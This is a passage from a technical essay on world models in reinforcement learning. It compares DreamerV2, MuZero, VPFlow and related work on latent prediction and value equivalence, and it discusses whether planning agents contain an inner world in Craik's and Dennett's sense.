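Dreamer doesn't use its decoder to choose actions. The agent improves its policy on simulated sequences of latent states, without turning them into images. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced DreamerV2, reports that the agent learned from 468 billion simulated states after 50 million real inputs. If predicting images helps the agent, it must do so by improving what the model learns during training.

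To measure this, the paper blocked one training signal at a time. In one version, the decoder still learned to draw the screen, but its errors no longer changed the latent states. In another, reward errors no longer changed them. Each agent played 55 Atari games for 200 million frames. The paper's preferred score counts the human world record as 1 and caps each game's score at 1.

| What shapes the latent states | Average, record = 1 | Median, relative to a human player |
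|---|---|---|
| Images and rewards | 0.25 | 164% |
| Images without rewards | 0.24 | 168% |
| Rewards without images | 0.01 | 4% |

Without the image signal, the agent did worse in 51 games and better in 3. Without the reward signal, it did worse in 22, better in 15 and the same in 18. The paper concludes that DreamerV2 learns a general representation from images alone, and suggests that latent states not tied to past rewards may generalise better.

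The experiment didn't test MuZero's training signal, although its result looks like the opposite of value equivalence. In DreamerV2, the networks that learn values and actions never change the world model. Blocking the learning signal from images therefore left the model with little more than rewards and the ends of episodes to learn from, whereas MuZero's model also learns from values and search results over several steps. DreamerV2's model was also still trained to make its latent states predictable, and without a working decoder to counter this, part of the drop may have come from those states collapsing. The finding that rewards hardly matter also depends on the measure. Without the reward signal, the mean score relative to a human player fell from 1,133% to 618%, though a few games dominate that figure.

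A rough comparison between DreamerV2 and MuZero favours value-based training. With 200 million frames, the final version of DreamerV2 reached a median of 215%, or 264% with adjusted settings, while MuZero Reanalyze reached 731%. The DreamerV2 paper estimates that MuZero Reanalyze took 80 days of processor time per game, compared with 10 for DreamerV2. DreamerV2 also played a harder version of the games, which sometimes repeated its previous action at random. The agents also plan differently, so the gap can't be credited to the training signal.

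DreamerV2 clearly trailed the model-free agents only in Video Pinball. The paper's explanation is that the ball, the most important object in the game, occupies a single pixel, so the image loss hardly encourages the model to represent it. No experiment in the paper tests this, for instance by enlarging the ball, but one would expect it from a loss that adds up errors across pixels.

### When latent prediction and value equivalence agree

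In theory, predicting latent states and getting values right can come to the same thing. Suppose a latent state is enough to predict two things exactly for every action: the expected reward, and the probability of each next latent state. For any policy that chooses its actions from the latent state, and any function *v* computed from it, one Bellman update in the model is then

Σ π(a | s) · [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ],

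where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next latent states. The real environment gives the same result, because every quantity in the formula is correct. A perfect self-predictive model that also predicts rewards is therefore value equivalent for every policy and value function that an agent can compute from its latent states. Its two requirements are essentially those of bisimulation.

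The reverse does not hold. The model that predicted *a* or *b* instead of *c* had the right values, but its predictions never matched the real next state. Such substitutions are allowed under value equivalence but not under latent prediction.

Rewards need no loss of their own if the latent state gives the correct value *q* of every action, assuming the best choices afterwards, and also predicts its own successor. The reward follows by subtraction:

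r(s, a) = q(s, a) − γ · E[ max q(s′, a′) ].

For the cleaning robot, going to the charger is worth 10 and waiting one step first is worth 9, so the reward for waiting must be 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

These results assume perfect predictions. They also need probabilities for the next latent states, which a deterministic model doesn't give. A deterministic model trained to minimise squared error predicts a blend of the possible latent states, which has the same problem as the blurred screens in Oh and colleagues' comparison. As long as every reward has been zero, a collapsed latent state meets both requirements, so the theory doesn't rule out collapse when rewards are rare.

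### Matching values instead of vectors

A predicted latent state can be close to the real one and still produce the wrong value. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, so the latent prediction error between them is small. But a value network that computes 10 times the first number minus 10 times the second gives −10 for one and +10 for the other.

Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compare what the agent would conclude from the two vectors. Their model predicts a latent state ŝ, and the same kind of value network estimates the value of every action from ŝ and from the real next state. The loss is

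loss = average over actions of [ Q(ŝ, a) − target(a) ]².

For the action the agent took next, the target combines the real rewards that followed with a later value estimate. For every other action, the target is the value computed from the real next observation. A game with 18 actions therefore supplies 18 value targets per step instead of one, which gives the model more to learn from. However, 17 of them are the agent's own estimates and may be wrong.

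Yue and colleagues keep the ordinary latent loss alongside the value comparison because value estimates early in training are too inaccurate to be much use for training the model, and latent prediction keeps training stable. In several control tasks and Atari games, they found that a model trained on latent prediction without the value comparison gave simulated states values that consistently differed from the returns that followed. They report that the combined method set new records among agents that don't search. They use the model only to shape the latent states, so the result doesn't show how well an agent could plan with it.

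### Language agents that predict what they will read

For an agent that works in text, the next observation is a sentence or a page, and a language model can predict it directly. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* trains an agent on household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. The only reward is 1 for finishing the task within 40 steps. To compare actions, the world model predicts the text that would follow each one, and a critic network estimates the chance of success from that text. The world model can learn from every step, although the reward comes only at the end.

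In a preliminary test on 274 games, a fixed policy proposed four actions at each step, and the agent carried out one of them.

| How the agent chose among the four | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 56.9% |
| Critic, with text predicted by an untrained language model | 61.7% |
| Critic, with text predicted by the trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic, with the real next text | 70.4% |

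Predicted text thus brought most of the benefit of real text. The predictions were exact in 99.7% of cases where the text followed from what the agent had already seen, but in only 26% of cases where the text revealed new objects. Deleting these objects from the real text lowered the success rate from 70.4% to 59.1%.

The full method uses such comparisons to train the policy, and the finished agent acts without the world model. With about the same amount of real experience, the method raised success from 63.5% to 87.5% on the household tasks and from 39.3% to 52.9% on harder science tasks. The agent still judges its actions by value, but the situations it evaluates come from a model trained on observations.

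Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, argue against predicting observations at all. They study agents that write machine-learning programs and must choose which to run, when a single run can take hours. Some agents ask a language model to predict how each program would perform. Lee and colleagues prove that such a prediction can't raise the best achievable accuracy, because the model computes it from the task and code the agent already has, and only a real run adds evidence.

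They also construct a case in which predicting everything leads to the wrong choice each time. A program's log has one entry for success and ten for progress. Program A succeeds with probability 0.8, and each of its progress entries is positive with probability 0.1. For program B, the figures are 0.3 and 0.9. A restricted model that must use one probability for all eleven entries fits the logs best with the averages:

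A: (0.8 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 ≈ 0.16

B: (0.3 + 10 × 0.9) / 11 ≈ 0.85

The model chooses B, although A is far more likely to succeed. It would choose A if it were trained on the success entry alone. The ten progress entries do the same harm as the clouds in the paddle game. Lee and colleagues also cite a web-browsing agent that did worse when it predicted the whole next page than when it predicted nothing.

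ForeCritic reads two programs and outputs the probability that each would score higher. After training on 5,000 pairs with known results, it picked the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 new pairs, and in 71.5% of the 501 pairs in which neither program had appeared in training. General-purpose language models were right 53% to 62% of the time. When ForeCritic replaced the trial runs of the programming agent AIDE, the average time per task fell from 3,164 to 725 seconds and the average score barely changed, with one run per task.

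The comparison shows the benefit of training on real results more than the benefit of leaving out observations, because the general-purpose models were not trained on such results. A fair test would train a second model on the same runs to predict their logs, and Lee and colleagues say they would have liked to compare training signals at matched scale. Their proof concerns the best possible selector, and a real network may fall well short of it. Observations can still help such a network learn, even if predicting them adds no evidence when it chooses. In the household tasks, the agent had thousands of observed steps to learn from but only one reward per attempt.

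### What recent agents use

Few recent agents that learn from images rely on rewards and values alone. EfficientZero kept MuZero's losses and added one for predicting latent states. TD-MPC2, which several control agents of 2026 build on, has no decoder and learns to predict latent states, rewards and values together. These agents use value equivalence as one part of their training objective.

Dreamer learned by reconstructing observations, but its successors have moved towards latent prediction. *DreamerPro* (2021), *MuDreamer* and *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) do not reconstruct observations. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) trains a Dreamer agent to predict the encoder's output for the next observation. The agent did better on tasks that require memory and navigation in three-dimensional rooms, and matched strong competitors on simulated control tasks. Removing parts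 of the method showed that the improvement came from predicting one step ahead with a network that reads the whole past sequence. So a decoder isn't essential if something else gives the latent state enough to represent.

Predicting observations lets a model learn from more data, an advantage that game experiments don't measure. Videos rarely come with rewards, so a model that learns only from rewards and values can't use most of them. Zidan and colleagues describe large models from Meta, DeepMind and NVIDIA that learn from such videos and then serve as simulators, for example for planning a robot's movements. Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts latent states instead of pixels, so latent prediction shares this advantage.

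*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3's reconstruction with two versions that predict latent states and use redundancy reduction. Task rewards don't shape the world model while the agent explores, and change it only later, when the agent adapts to a particular task. According to the paper, the versions also differ in their additional predictors and loss weights, so the comparison is between whole strategies and doesn't isolate the effect of the training signal.

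Training without any observation or latent target is still reasonable when experience is easy to generate and the score depends on almost everything the agent observes. Go is the clearest example, because an agent can play millions of games against itself and nearly every stone can affect the result. ForeCritic suggests another use in single-step decisions, where there are no future states to simulate and so no need for a latent state that stays accurate over many steps.

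## Can the model serve a goal it was not trained on?

Wei and colleagues point out that an agent with a model can in principle plan for changing goals. If the model predicts the next state, its designers can attach a new reward to the predicted states and let the agent plan again. But if the model learned only what affects one reward, its latent states may leave out something that the new reward depends on.

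### Two interchangeable rooms

Suppose the cleaning robot works on a grid of four cells. It stands in a hall, with the charger to the west, one room to the north and another to the south. Reaching the charger earns 10 and ends the episode. The rooms give no reward, and every action in a room returns the robot to the hall in one step. With γ at 0.9, each room is worth 0.9 times as much as the hall under every policy. A model can therefore use a single latent state for both rooms and still be properly value equivalent for every policy.

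Now the reward changes. The north room is always dirty, and the robot earns 10 for every visit. The south room is always clean and earns nothing, and neither does the charger. Always going north gives the hall a value *v* that satisfies

v = 0.9 × (10 + 0.9 × v),

which is about 47.4. Always going south is worth 0. But the merged latent state allows only one predicted reward for both rooms. If the data contain equally many visits to each, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 5, and the model gives both policies a value of about 23.7. Retraining the reward predictor alone can't fix this, because the latent state no longer shows which room the robot is in. The agent has to relearn the latent states themselves.

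Each new reward adds value functions that the model must get right, so fewer models remain equivalent. We can work out how many rewards would leave only the true one. Take a fixed policy and a set of rewards that each pay 1 in a single state. The value of state *s* under the reward for state *g* is then the expected discounted number of visits to *g*, starting from *s*. Arranged in a matrix, these values are

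M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹,

where *P* holds the transition probabilities under the policy and *I* is the identity matrix. Inverting *M* gives back *P*. A model with the right values for all these rewards must therefore have the right transition probabilities for that policy, and repeating this with one policy per action covers the whole environment. One reward for each state is thus enough.

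### What a broadly competent agent must have learned

That argument assumes that the agent has a model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) assume only that the agent behaves competently. They prove that any agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to actions, even if its designers never gave it a model.

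The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. Its policy is deterministic and chooses each action based on the history so far and a goal.

A simple goal asks for certain states or actions now, at the next step or eventually. Composite goals put such sub-goals in sequence and may offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The depth of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent up to depth *n*, with failure rate δ, if for every goal of that depth or less

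P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible policy).

Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of the probability of each next state, for every state and action, with a limit on the error.

Their proof shows how to extract these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that driving north from the hall works with probability 0.7, and that otherwise the robot slips and stays where it is. An observer who doesn't know this number tells the robot to try driving north ten times, after first turning left to bet that at most *r* of the tries will work or right to bet that more than *r* will. The robot achieves its goal if it makes the ten tries and its bet is correct.

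When *r* is 6, the chances are 35% for "at most" and 65% for "more than", so the best choice is to turn right. When *r* is 7, they are 62% and 38%, so it is best to turn left. The observer raises *r* step by step and sees the robot switch at 7. The robot would switch there for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more tries would narrow that range. The estimate is less precise if the robot is less competent. With a failure rate of 0.4, it might not switch until 8, because at 7 the worse alternative still has more than 60% of the better one's chance.

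The observer repeats this for every state, action and next state, without examining the agent's internal workings. If *p* is the true probability, the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For *p* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.10 at a depth of 50 and 0.03 at a depth of 500. An agent that fails much more often, with δ = 0.9, needs goals about nine times as deep to reach the same limit. For a rare event with *p* = 0.001, the limit at δ = 0.1 and a depth of 50 is about 0.007, or seven times the probability itself, so a competent agent may have learned almost nothing about such events.

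Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The extracted model's average error was still low, and it shrank at about the rate in the formula as the depth of the goals that the agent could handle increased.

### Agents with immediate or narrow goals

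The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. To reach the north room in one step, the robot needs to know which action is most likely to get it there, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such goals places no limit on any single transition probability.

An agent trained on a single reward, like MuZero in one game, also falls outside the theorem. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an observer could learn from such an agent. If the observer starts with no knowledge of the environment, then for a very broad class of rewards an optimal deterministic policy provides exactly

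|S| · log₂ |A| bits,

which is what it takes to list one action for each state. For the version of Four Rooms with 68 states and 4 actions, that is 136 bits, while a full transition model has 18,224 free numbers.

### Objections to the theorem

General agents "contain" world models, as the title puts it, only in the sense that their policies determine one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show that the agent uses that model to plan. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that such proofs extract the model by giving the agent different tasks, and asks instead what the agent's memory has to hold. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) shows that an agent that does well on average at betting on the results of actions needs a memory that separates situations with clearly different odds. This is closer to a claim about what is inside the agent, but it assumes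 that the agent bets well on results, which is already a form of prediction.

A similar doubt applies to the "wide range of goals" in the original proof, which depends on one peculiar family of goals that require the agent to repeat an action many times and get a certain count. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random or can't see the full state, if δ is below one half. In the extended proof, the best policy moves mostly at random. The agent only has to reason at the first step, when it works out which alternative is more likely, in effect estimating a probability. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking time might make the result false. MuZero's discounting in Atari is such a penalty.

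Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. In the example with ten tries, each goal covers all 1,024 possible sequences of successes and slips. Each simpler goal offers only two sequences, such as slipping once or driving north successfully *m* times in a row. The chance of slipping is 0.3, and the chance of *m* successes is 0.343 for *m* = 3 and 0.240 for *m* = 4. The robot therefore switches from the successes to the slip at *m* = 4, so the observer can conclude that the chance of slipping is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

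The extension to hidden states is limited because its goals refer to the real states even when the agent can't observe them, so the agent may achieve a goal without knowing it. For most agents in practice, the goals would refer only to observations, and Cifuentes notes that an optimal agent for such goals need not have learned the underlying environment.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) disputes the assumption that the agent is competent at every goal, arguing that general agents are usually close to optimal only at a few critical steps, such as opening a key door. When an agent doesn't meet the theorem's condition, a false model can fit its behaviour equally well. The paper therefore proposes certifying single transitions with tasks designed to test them. The experiment with 20 states suggests that average competence may be enough for a good estimate, but that environment was tiny.

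To extract an agent's model, an observer also needs to know how competent the agent is. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same questions recover that model even if it is wrong.

### MuZero in new levels and new tasks

New surroundings and new rewards test different abilities. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested MuZero on both in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*.

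The tests in new surroundings used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game for 30 million frames, then played levels they had never seen, where the same things earned rewards. On a scale where 1 is the maximum score, MuZero averaged 0.50, and a model-free agent with the same network design scored 0.36. That agent scored 0.45 when it also learned a value-equivalent model but did not plan with it. Much of MuZero's advantage therefore came from learning the model, which improved the network even without planning.

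Adding training signals from observations raised MuZero's score further, to 0.57 with screen reconstruction and 0.64 with latent state prediction. Anand and colleagues also trained a decoder on MuZero's latent states without changing them. In the game Chaser, they found that the original MuZero's latent states encoded the player's position precisely at the current step but lost it in the predicted steps, while the version trained on reconstruction kept it. The player's position clearly affects the score, so in theory MuZero's losses should have preserved it.

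To test generalization to new rewards, they used Meta-World, in which a robot arm performs tasks such as pushing an object or picking it up. They trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks and tested them on others, first without practice and then after 10 million steps of practice. The table shows how often the agents succeeded.

| New tasks | Model-free agent | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
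| After 10 training tasks, no practice | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| After 45 training tasks, no practice | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| After 10 training tasks, with practice | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| After 45 training tasks, with practice | 78.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

MuZero succeeded on its training tasks 97.6% of the time when trained on 10 tasks and 77.2% when trained on 45. Little of this success carried over to tasks with new rewards, although MuZero learned them faster than an agent that started from scratch. Reconstruction had helped in new levels but made no clear difference here. It slightly raised success rates at the end of practice but didn't reduce the total number of failures during practice.

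Anand and colleagues suggest that value-equivalent models may be poorly suited to new tasks because they over-represent whatever mattered for the old ones, as in the merged-rooms example. They also give two other possible reasons. The training data came mostly from behaviour that suited the old tasks, and the agent wasn't told the new reward, which it would have had to discover even with a perfect model. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, but the weak effect of reconstruction suggests that missing information was not the only one.

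### One value function for many goals

A goal-conditioned value function avoids the problem of the unknown reward by taking the goal as an input. The network computes *V*(*s*, *g*), the value of state *s* when the agent is trying to reach state *g*, instead of *V*(*s*). The user sets a new task by supplying a new *g*.

The training data need no rewards. If a recording passes through one state and reaches another *d* steps later, the later state can serve as a goal that the agent achieved in *d* steps. A recording of 100 states therefore yields 4,950 pairs of a starting point and a goal. If every step before the goal costs 1, the return is

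R = −(1 − γᵈ) / (1 − γ).

Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, use this return as the only training signal for a world model. An encoder turns the current state and the goal into latent states, and a dynamics function predicts the latent states that follow the recorded actions. The loss at each simulated step is

( V(ŝ, g) − R )²,

where *ŝ* is the predicted latent state and *R* is the return from the real state at that step. Nothing compares *ŝ* with the encoder's output for the next observation. Hu and Xu call two latent states value equivalent for a goal if *V* gives them the same value.

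The dynamics function doesn't receive the goal, so a single prediction has to give the right value for every goal in the data. The robot's charger is two steps from either room, so with γ at 0.9 the return is −1.9 from both, and one latent state could represent both rooms. But if the goal is the north room, the return is 0 from the north room and −1.9 from the south room, so the model has to represent them with different states. In the same way, it takes distances to several landmarks to determine a position, because the distance to one leaves a circle of possibilities.

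Hu and Xu tested VPFlow on 30 collections of recordings from OGBench, a benchmark for reaching goals in mazes and with a robot arm. When the agent received the state directly, it reached the goal 63.2% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the best model-free method in the comparison. When it received images, the figures were 37.6% and 27.5%. VPFlow did worse than the best model-free method in the image-based ant mazes (61.0% against 68.2%) and puzzles (18.3% against 28.2%). The comparison left out hierarchical methods, which break a distant goal into nearer ones.

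The search matters as much as the model. VPFlow's policy turns random noise into actions that resemble the recorded ones, and the planner searches over the noise instead of the actions. Without any search, the average success rate across all 30 collections was 28.0%. Searching over the noise raised it to 52.1%, while a standard search over the actions lowered it to 10.0%. Like MuZero's policy prior, the noise keeps the search close to the model's training data.

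Hu and Xu conclude that planning needs accurate values but not accurate states. When they trained the model to predict the next latent state instead, its prediction error fell by one to eight orders of magnitude, but its success rate didn't improve on any of the four collections they compared. On one, it dropped from 79.2% to 0% because the latent states collapsed. The model in that comparison had none of the usual protections against collapse, so this result is weak evidence about well-designed self-predictive models.

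VPFlow's model may also represent the state well despite a large latent error. If a predicted latent state gives the right value for every goal, it encodes the distance to every goal, even if it is far from the vector the encoder produces.

### How general the model becomes

Training a value-equivalent model on more goals makes it more general, because it must distinguish any two situations that have different values under at least one of them. The gain depends on how much the goals differ. A model could perform well on 45 robot-arm tasks and still leave out anything that affects none of them, including side effects that nobody rewards.

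VPFlow gets far more goals from its recordings, but each one is a state to reach. From *V*(*s*, *g*), the robot can work out how long it would take to reach the charger, but not how to get there without crossing a wet floor. The recordings show how long the recorded behaviour took to reach a state, which may be much longer than necessary. They also contain only successful examples for each goal, because the goals are states that the agent did reach, so the values may be too optimistic where chance can prevent success.

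Using whole screens as goals can also bring back details that value equivalence was supposed to remove. In the paddle game, clouds drift at a steady speed, so how far they move between two screens shows how many steps separate the screens. The model needs that number to minimize VPFlow's loss, so training would push it to track the clouds. A model that has to serve more goals can leave out less, so what it has to represent gets closer to what an observation-predicting model represents.

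## Does search in such a model test hypotheses about a world?

An agent can use a model trained for a single goal to try out actions before taking them, even though such a model can leave out most of the agent's surroundings. This resembles testing a hypothesis. Whether the agent is experimenting in an inner world depends on which hypothesis the search tests and on how much a model must have in common with the real world to count as a world itself.

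### What search can reject

A planning agent relies on hypotheses about which action is best and on a hypothesis about how the world works, which is its model. Search can reject an action before the agent takes it, but it can't reject the model, because the model supplies the result of every simulation.

In the cleaning robot example, the model wrongly rewards waiting, so the search rejects going to the charger. Running 800 simulations instead of 50 doesn't help, because all of them take the reward for waiting from the same function. But if the robot actually waits once, it earns nothing, which contradicts the prediction. Once training has pushed the predicted reward for waiting below 1, waiting forever is worth less in the model than the 10 for going, and the search again favours going.

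If θ stands for the network's parameters, the two processes are

search: find the action *a* that maximises Q(s, a; θ), with θ fixed

training: change θ to reduce the loss on real experience.

So what search really tests is "this action is best if the model is right".

Search can reveal a conflict between the network's own estimates. For example, the value function might give the robot's current state a value of 10 while the search arrives at 20. This doesn't prove an error, because the search may have found a better plan than the one behind the first estimate. Agreement wouldn't prove accuracy either, since the value function and the model learned from the same experience and may share the same mistake.

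Acting in the real environment only partly tests MuZero's model. If the model predicts a latent state that represents the north room but the robot ends up in the south room, the mistake affects the loss only if it changes a predicted reward, value or policy.

MuZero also doesn't choose real actions to test its model. Some other agents do something closer to an experiment. In methods that He and colleagues describe, the model's prediction errors or uncertainty serve as a kind of reward, so the agent plans its way to situations where the model may be wrong.

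### Craik's working models

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking consists of running a model. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will bear a train describes the bridge in words or numbers, reasons from that description to a result, and uses the result to predict how the real bridge will behave. The prediction is similar to what the engineer would have learned by building the bridge and sending a train over it. An animal that carries such a "small-scale model" of its surroundings and its own possible actions can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise.

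MuZero's planning fits these three steps quite well. The representation function translates the board into a latent state, the dynamics function derives further latent states, and the agent translates the outcome back into a move.

Craik's definition of a model is more demanding. A model must have a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates, by which he means that it works in the same way in the aspects under consideration. His example is Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine made of pulleys on levers. It looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of several frequencies, and the result rises and falls as the tide does.

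The tide predictor is comparable to MuZero because its output is also a single number, the height of the water. It is a model because of how it produces that number. A printed table of the same heights would predict the tide just as well, but by Craik's definition it would presumably not be a model, because nothing in it works like a tide. The motionless model described earlier has the same shortcoming. Its values are right, but it doesn't reproduce the agent's alternation between two states, which is the only thing that happens in that environment.

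Craik accepts that every model breaks down somewhere, either because it lacks a property of the real process or because it has one that the real process lacks, so an impossible move alone does not disqualify a model. But he also warns that a symbol is liable to mislead if it stands for two distinct types of thing, as the single latent state for the north and south rooms does. That state does no harm as long as only the distance to the charger matters, but it misleads the robot once one room starts to give a reward.

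### Dennett's Popperian creatures

Daniel Dennett, in *Kinds of Minds* (1996), sorts creatures by how they find good actions. Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, and natural selection removes those that behave badly. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out actions and repeat the ones that bring a reward. This works unless an early mistake kills them. Popperian creatures discard the worst actions before trying them. In the philosopher Karl Popper's phrase, this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".

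MuZero fits two of these categories, Skinnerian and Popperian. Its search rejects moves before playing them, as a Popperian creature would, but it learned to evaluate moves from the rewards of real ones, as a Skinnerian creature would. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, recommends treating the categories as nested, so that a creature can belong to both.

The hypotheses rejected in this way are about actions. One of Dennett's examples illustrates the limit. An infant refuses to crawl onto a pane of strong glass over a drop, although it has never fallen. It rejects the action because of an inherited reaction, which is wrong about the glass. Hesitating longer won't correct that reaction, just as running more simulations won't correct the robot's model.

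Dennett argues that to discard bad actions more reliably than chance, a creature needs an inner environment that contains a lot of information about the outer one. He insists that it need not be a replica, so an inner stove doesn't have to be hot enough to burn an inner finger. Flight simulators let pilots make mistakes safely, but learning from a book that explained every emergency would also be Popperian, if less effective. The information can even take the form of a bodily reaction. A rat that has been sick after eating a new food later avoids anything that smells like it, and Dennett counts this aversion as a way of filtering actions too.

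Like the rat's nausea, a value function rates a contemplated situation as good or bad without showing what would happen next. So by Dennett's standard, an agent can be Popperian with little more than a scoring device based on good information, whereas Craik's standard requires something that works like the world. Much of the disagreement about whether MuZero has an inner world comes from people using different standards.

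### Five tests for an inner world

Later philosophers tried to say when something inside a system represents the world by sharing its structure, as a map does, instead of merely reacting to it, as a smoke detector does. Robert Cummins gave an account of representation by simulation in *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989). William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that internal models of this kind deserve to be called representations but mere detectors do not.

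Sharing structure with something is not enough to represent it, because almost any two complicated things share some structure if one can choose which parts to pair up. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski, in *Structural Representations* (2017), therefore require that the similarity help cause the system's success. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), likewise requires that the system exploit the correspondence. For example, a rat has brain cells that fire at particular places, and the links between the cells match the layout of those places. On Shea's account, the links represent the layout only if the rat uses the match, for instance to choose a route.

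These accounts, together with Craik's and Dennett's, suggest five tests.

| Test | Question | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Detachment | Can the model run without new input from the senses? | Common in accounts of structural representation |
| Counterfactual actions | Does it give correct results for actions that the agent doesn't take? | Inferred from Craik's trial of alternatives |
| Structure | Do its steps match steps in the world, and does success depend on the match? | Craik, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, Shea |
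| Error | Can it be wrong about the world? | Common in accounts of structural representation |
| Reuse | Can the agent use it for a new purpose? | Inferred from an experiment that Dennett describes |

All of these works appeared before MuZero, so every verdict on MuZero is an inference from their criteria.

**Detachment.** MuZero passes this test, though only for the length of one search, since it encodes a new observation after every real move.

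**Counterfactual actions.** The dynamics function takes an action as input, so the search can compare what follows from each possible action in the same situation. This comparison has the form the test requires, but the predictions can be unreliable. He et al. found larger errors for action sequences that the agent rarely chose, and the search often failed without the policy prior to keep it away from such sequences. The function also returns a next latent state for an illegal chess move or a move after checkmate, even though no correct one exists.

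**Structure.** Let *o* be an observation, *a* an action and *o′* the next observation in an environment without chance events. If the model works like the environment, simulating the action should lead to the same latent state as taking it and encoding the result:

g(h(o), a) = h(o′).

MuZero's training aims, in effect, only for

f(g(h(o), a)) = f(h(o′)),

along with the correct reward. The first equation implies the second, but the second can hold when the first does not. (EfficientZero's consistency loss pushes the model towards the first.)

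The first equation is stricter than the test requires. A simulated state and an encoded one could represent the same position in different codes, and the model's steps would still match the world's. To show this, we would need a fixed translation from simulated states to positions and evidence that disturbing the match makes planning worse. MuZero's training allows such a correspondence but doesn't guarantee it. In earlier work cited by He and colleagues, the dynamics function diverged significantly from real transitions.

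A predicted reward of 2 is wrong if the environment gives no reward, and the loss measures the error. It is harder to say what would make a predicted latent state wrong, because training gives it no target of its own. The grid model moves the agent diagonally, which the real grid doesn't allow. If its states stand for cells, the model is wrong about where the agent goes, but if they stand only for amounts of future reward, it may contain no error.

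Shea's approach suggests deciding by asking which correspondence explains the agent's success. If planning works only because impossible moves cancel out and the totals are right, the explanation refers to the totals and not to the cells. The states would then represent future rewards, and the error test would apply only to those rewards.

Dennett describes experiments from the 1930s and 1940s in which rats explored a maze that contained no food. When the experimenters later put food in it, these rats found the food much more easily than rats that had never seen the maze, because they had learned the layout before it was useful to them.

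MuZero's training would do little to make it do the same. Without rewards, the model could represent every corridor with the same latent state and still fit all the reward and value data, and its search would mostly repeat the policy prior. MuZero did carry over some skill to new tasks in Anand and colleagues' robot-arm experiments, but only after training on other tasks with rewards. MuZero's design fails this test more clearly than the other four.

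### A map or a scoring device?

One can argue that MuZero's model contains an inner world even though it omits and distorts things, because every map does too. The London Underground map shows stations in the wrong places and at the wrong distances, but passengers use it without trouble. A map is good if it serves its purpose, and MuZero's model guides its actions with great success. In Go, the model also supported far longer searches than those used in training, which is hard to explain if its steps had nothing to do with how stones affect each other.

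However, the Underground map distorts distances but gets the connections right, which passengers need to plan a route. A model with impossible moves and correct totals is more like a list of travel times from each station to the airport. Every entry may be correct, and a passenger who knows where each train stops next can use the list to get to the airport. But the list doesn't show the lines, and it is useless for getting anywhere else.

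The difference has practical consequences, because errors that cancel out under one reward may not cancel under another. Take the earlier model that predicts *a* or *b*, worth 0 and 1, instead of *c*, worth 0.5. It gives the action the right value of 0.45. Suppose that the value of *b* now rises to 2, and the agent learns this. The two results are

environment: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

model: 0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.9.

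A change in a state that the action never reaches has doubled the action's predicted value. A model with the right connections would have handled the change without having its transitions retrained. This is why the structure test and the reuse test tend to give the same result.

The difference between the list and the map is one of degree. With a separate list for every destination, a passenger could work out which stations are neighbours and draw the network. Similarly, the values for enough different rewards determine all the transition probabilities. A model trained on one reward has only the equivalent of one list. MuZero's loss is stricter than the theory in some respects, because it penalizes errors in each predicted reward along the way and also trains the model to predict good moves. "Scoring device" is a fair name for some models that value equivalence allows, but it is probably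 too weak a description of the model that MuZero learned for Go.

### Is the model just a deeper value network?

He and colleagues' speculation that the model mainly helps the network to represent values and policies goes further than calling it a scoring device. When the search looks three actions ahead, it computes

f(g(g(g(h(o), a₁), a₂), a₃)).

One can read this as a simulation of three steps, or as a single deep network that takes an observation and three actions, applies *g* as a layer three times, and returns a value. The formula fits both readings equally well. He et al. compare the model's role to that of the built-in planning structures in networks like TreeQN, except that MuZero's policy prior makes its planning more cautious.

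Some results fit this suggestion. In Anand and colleagues' tests on new game levels, nearly two thirds of MuZero's advantage over the model-free agent came from learning the model, without any planning. MuZero also played Atari games well with a single simulation per move.

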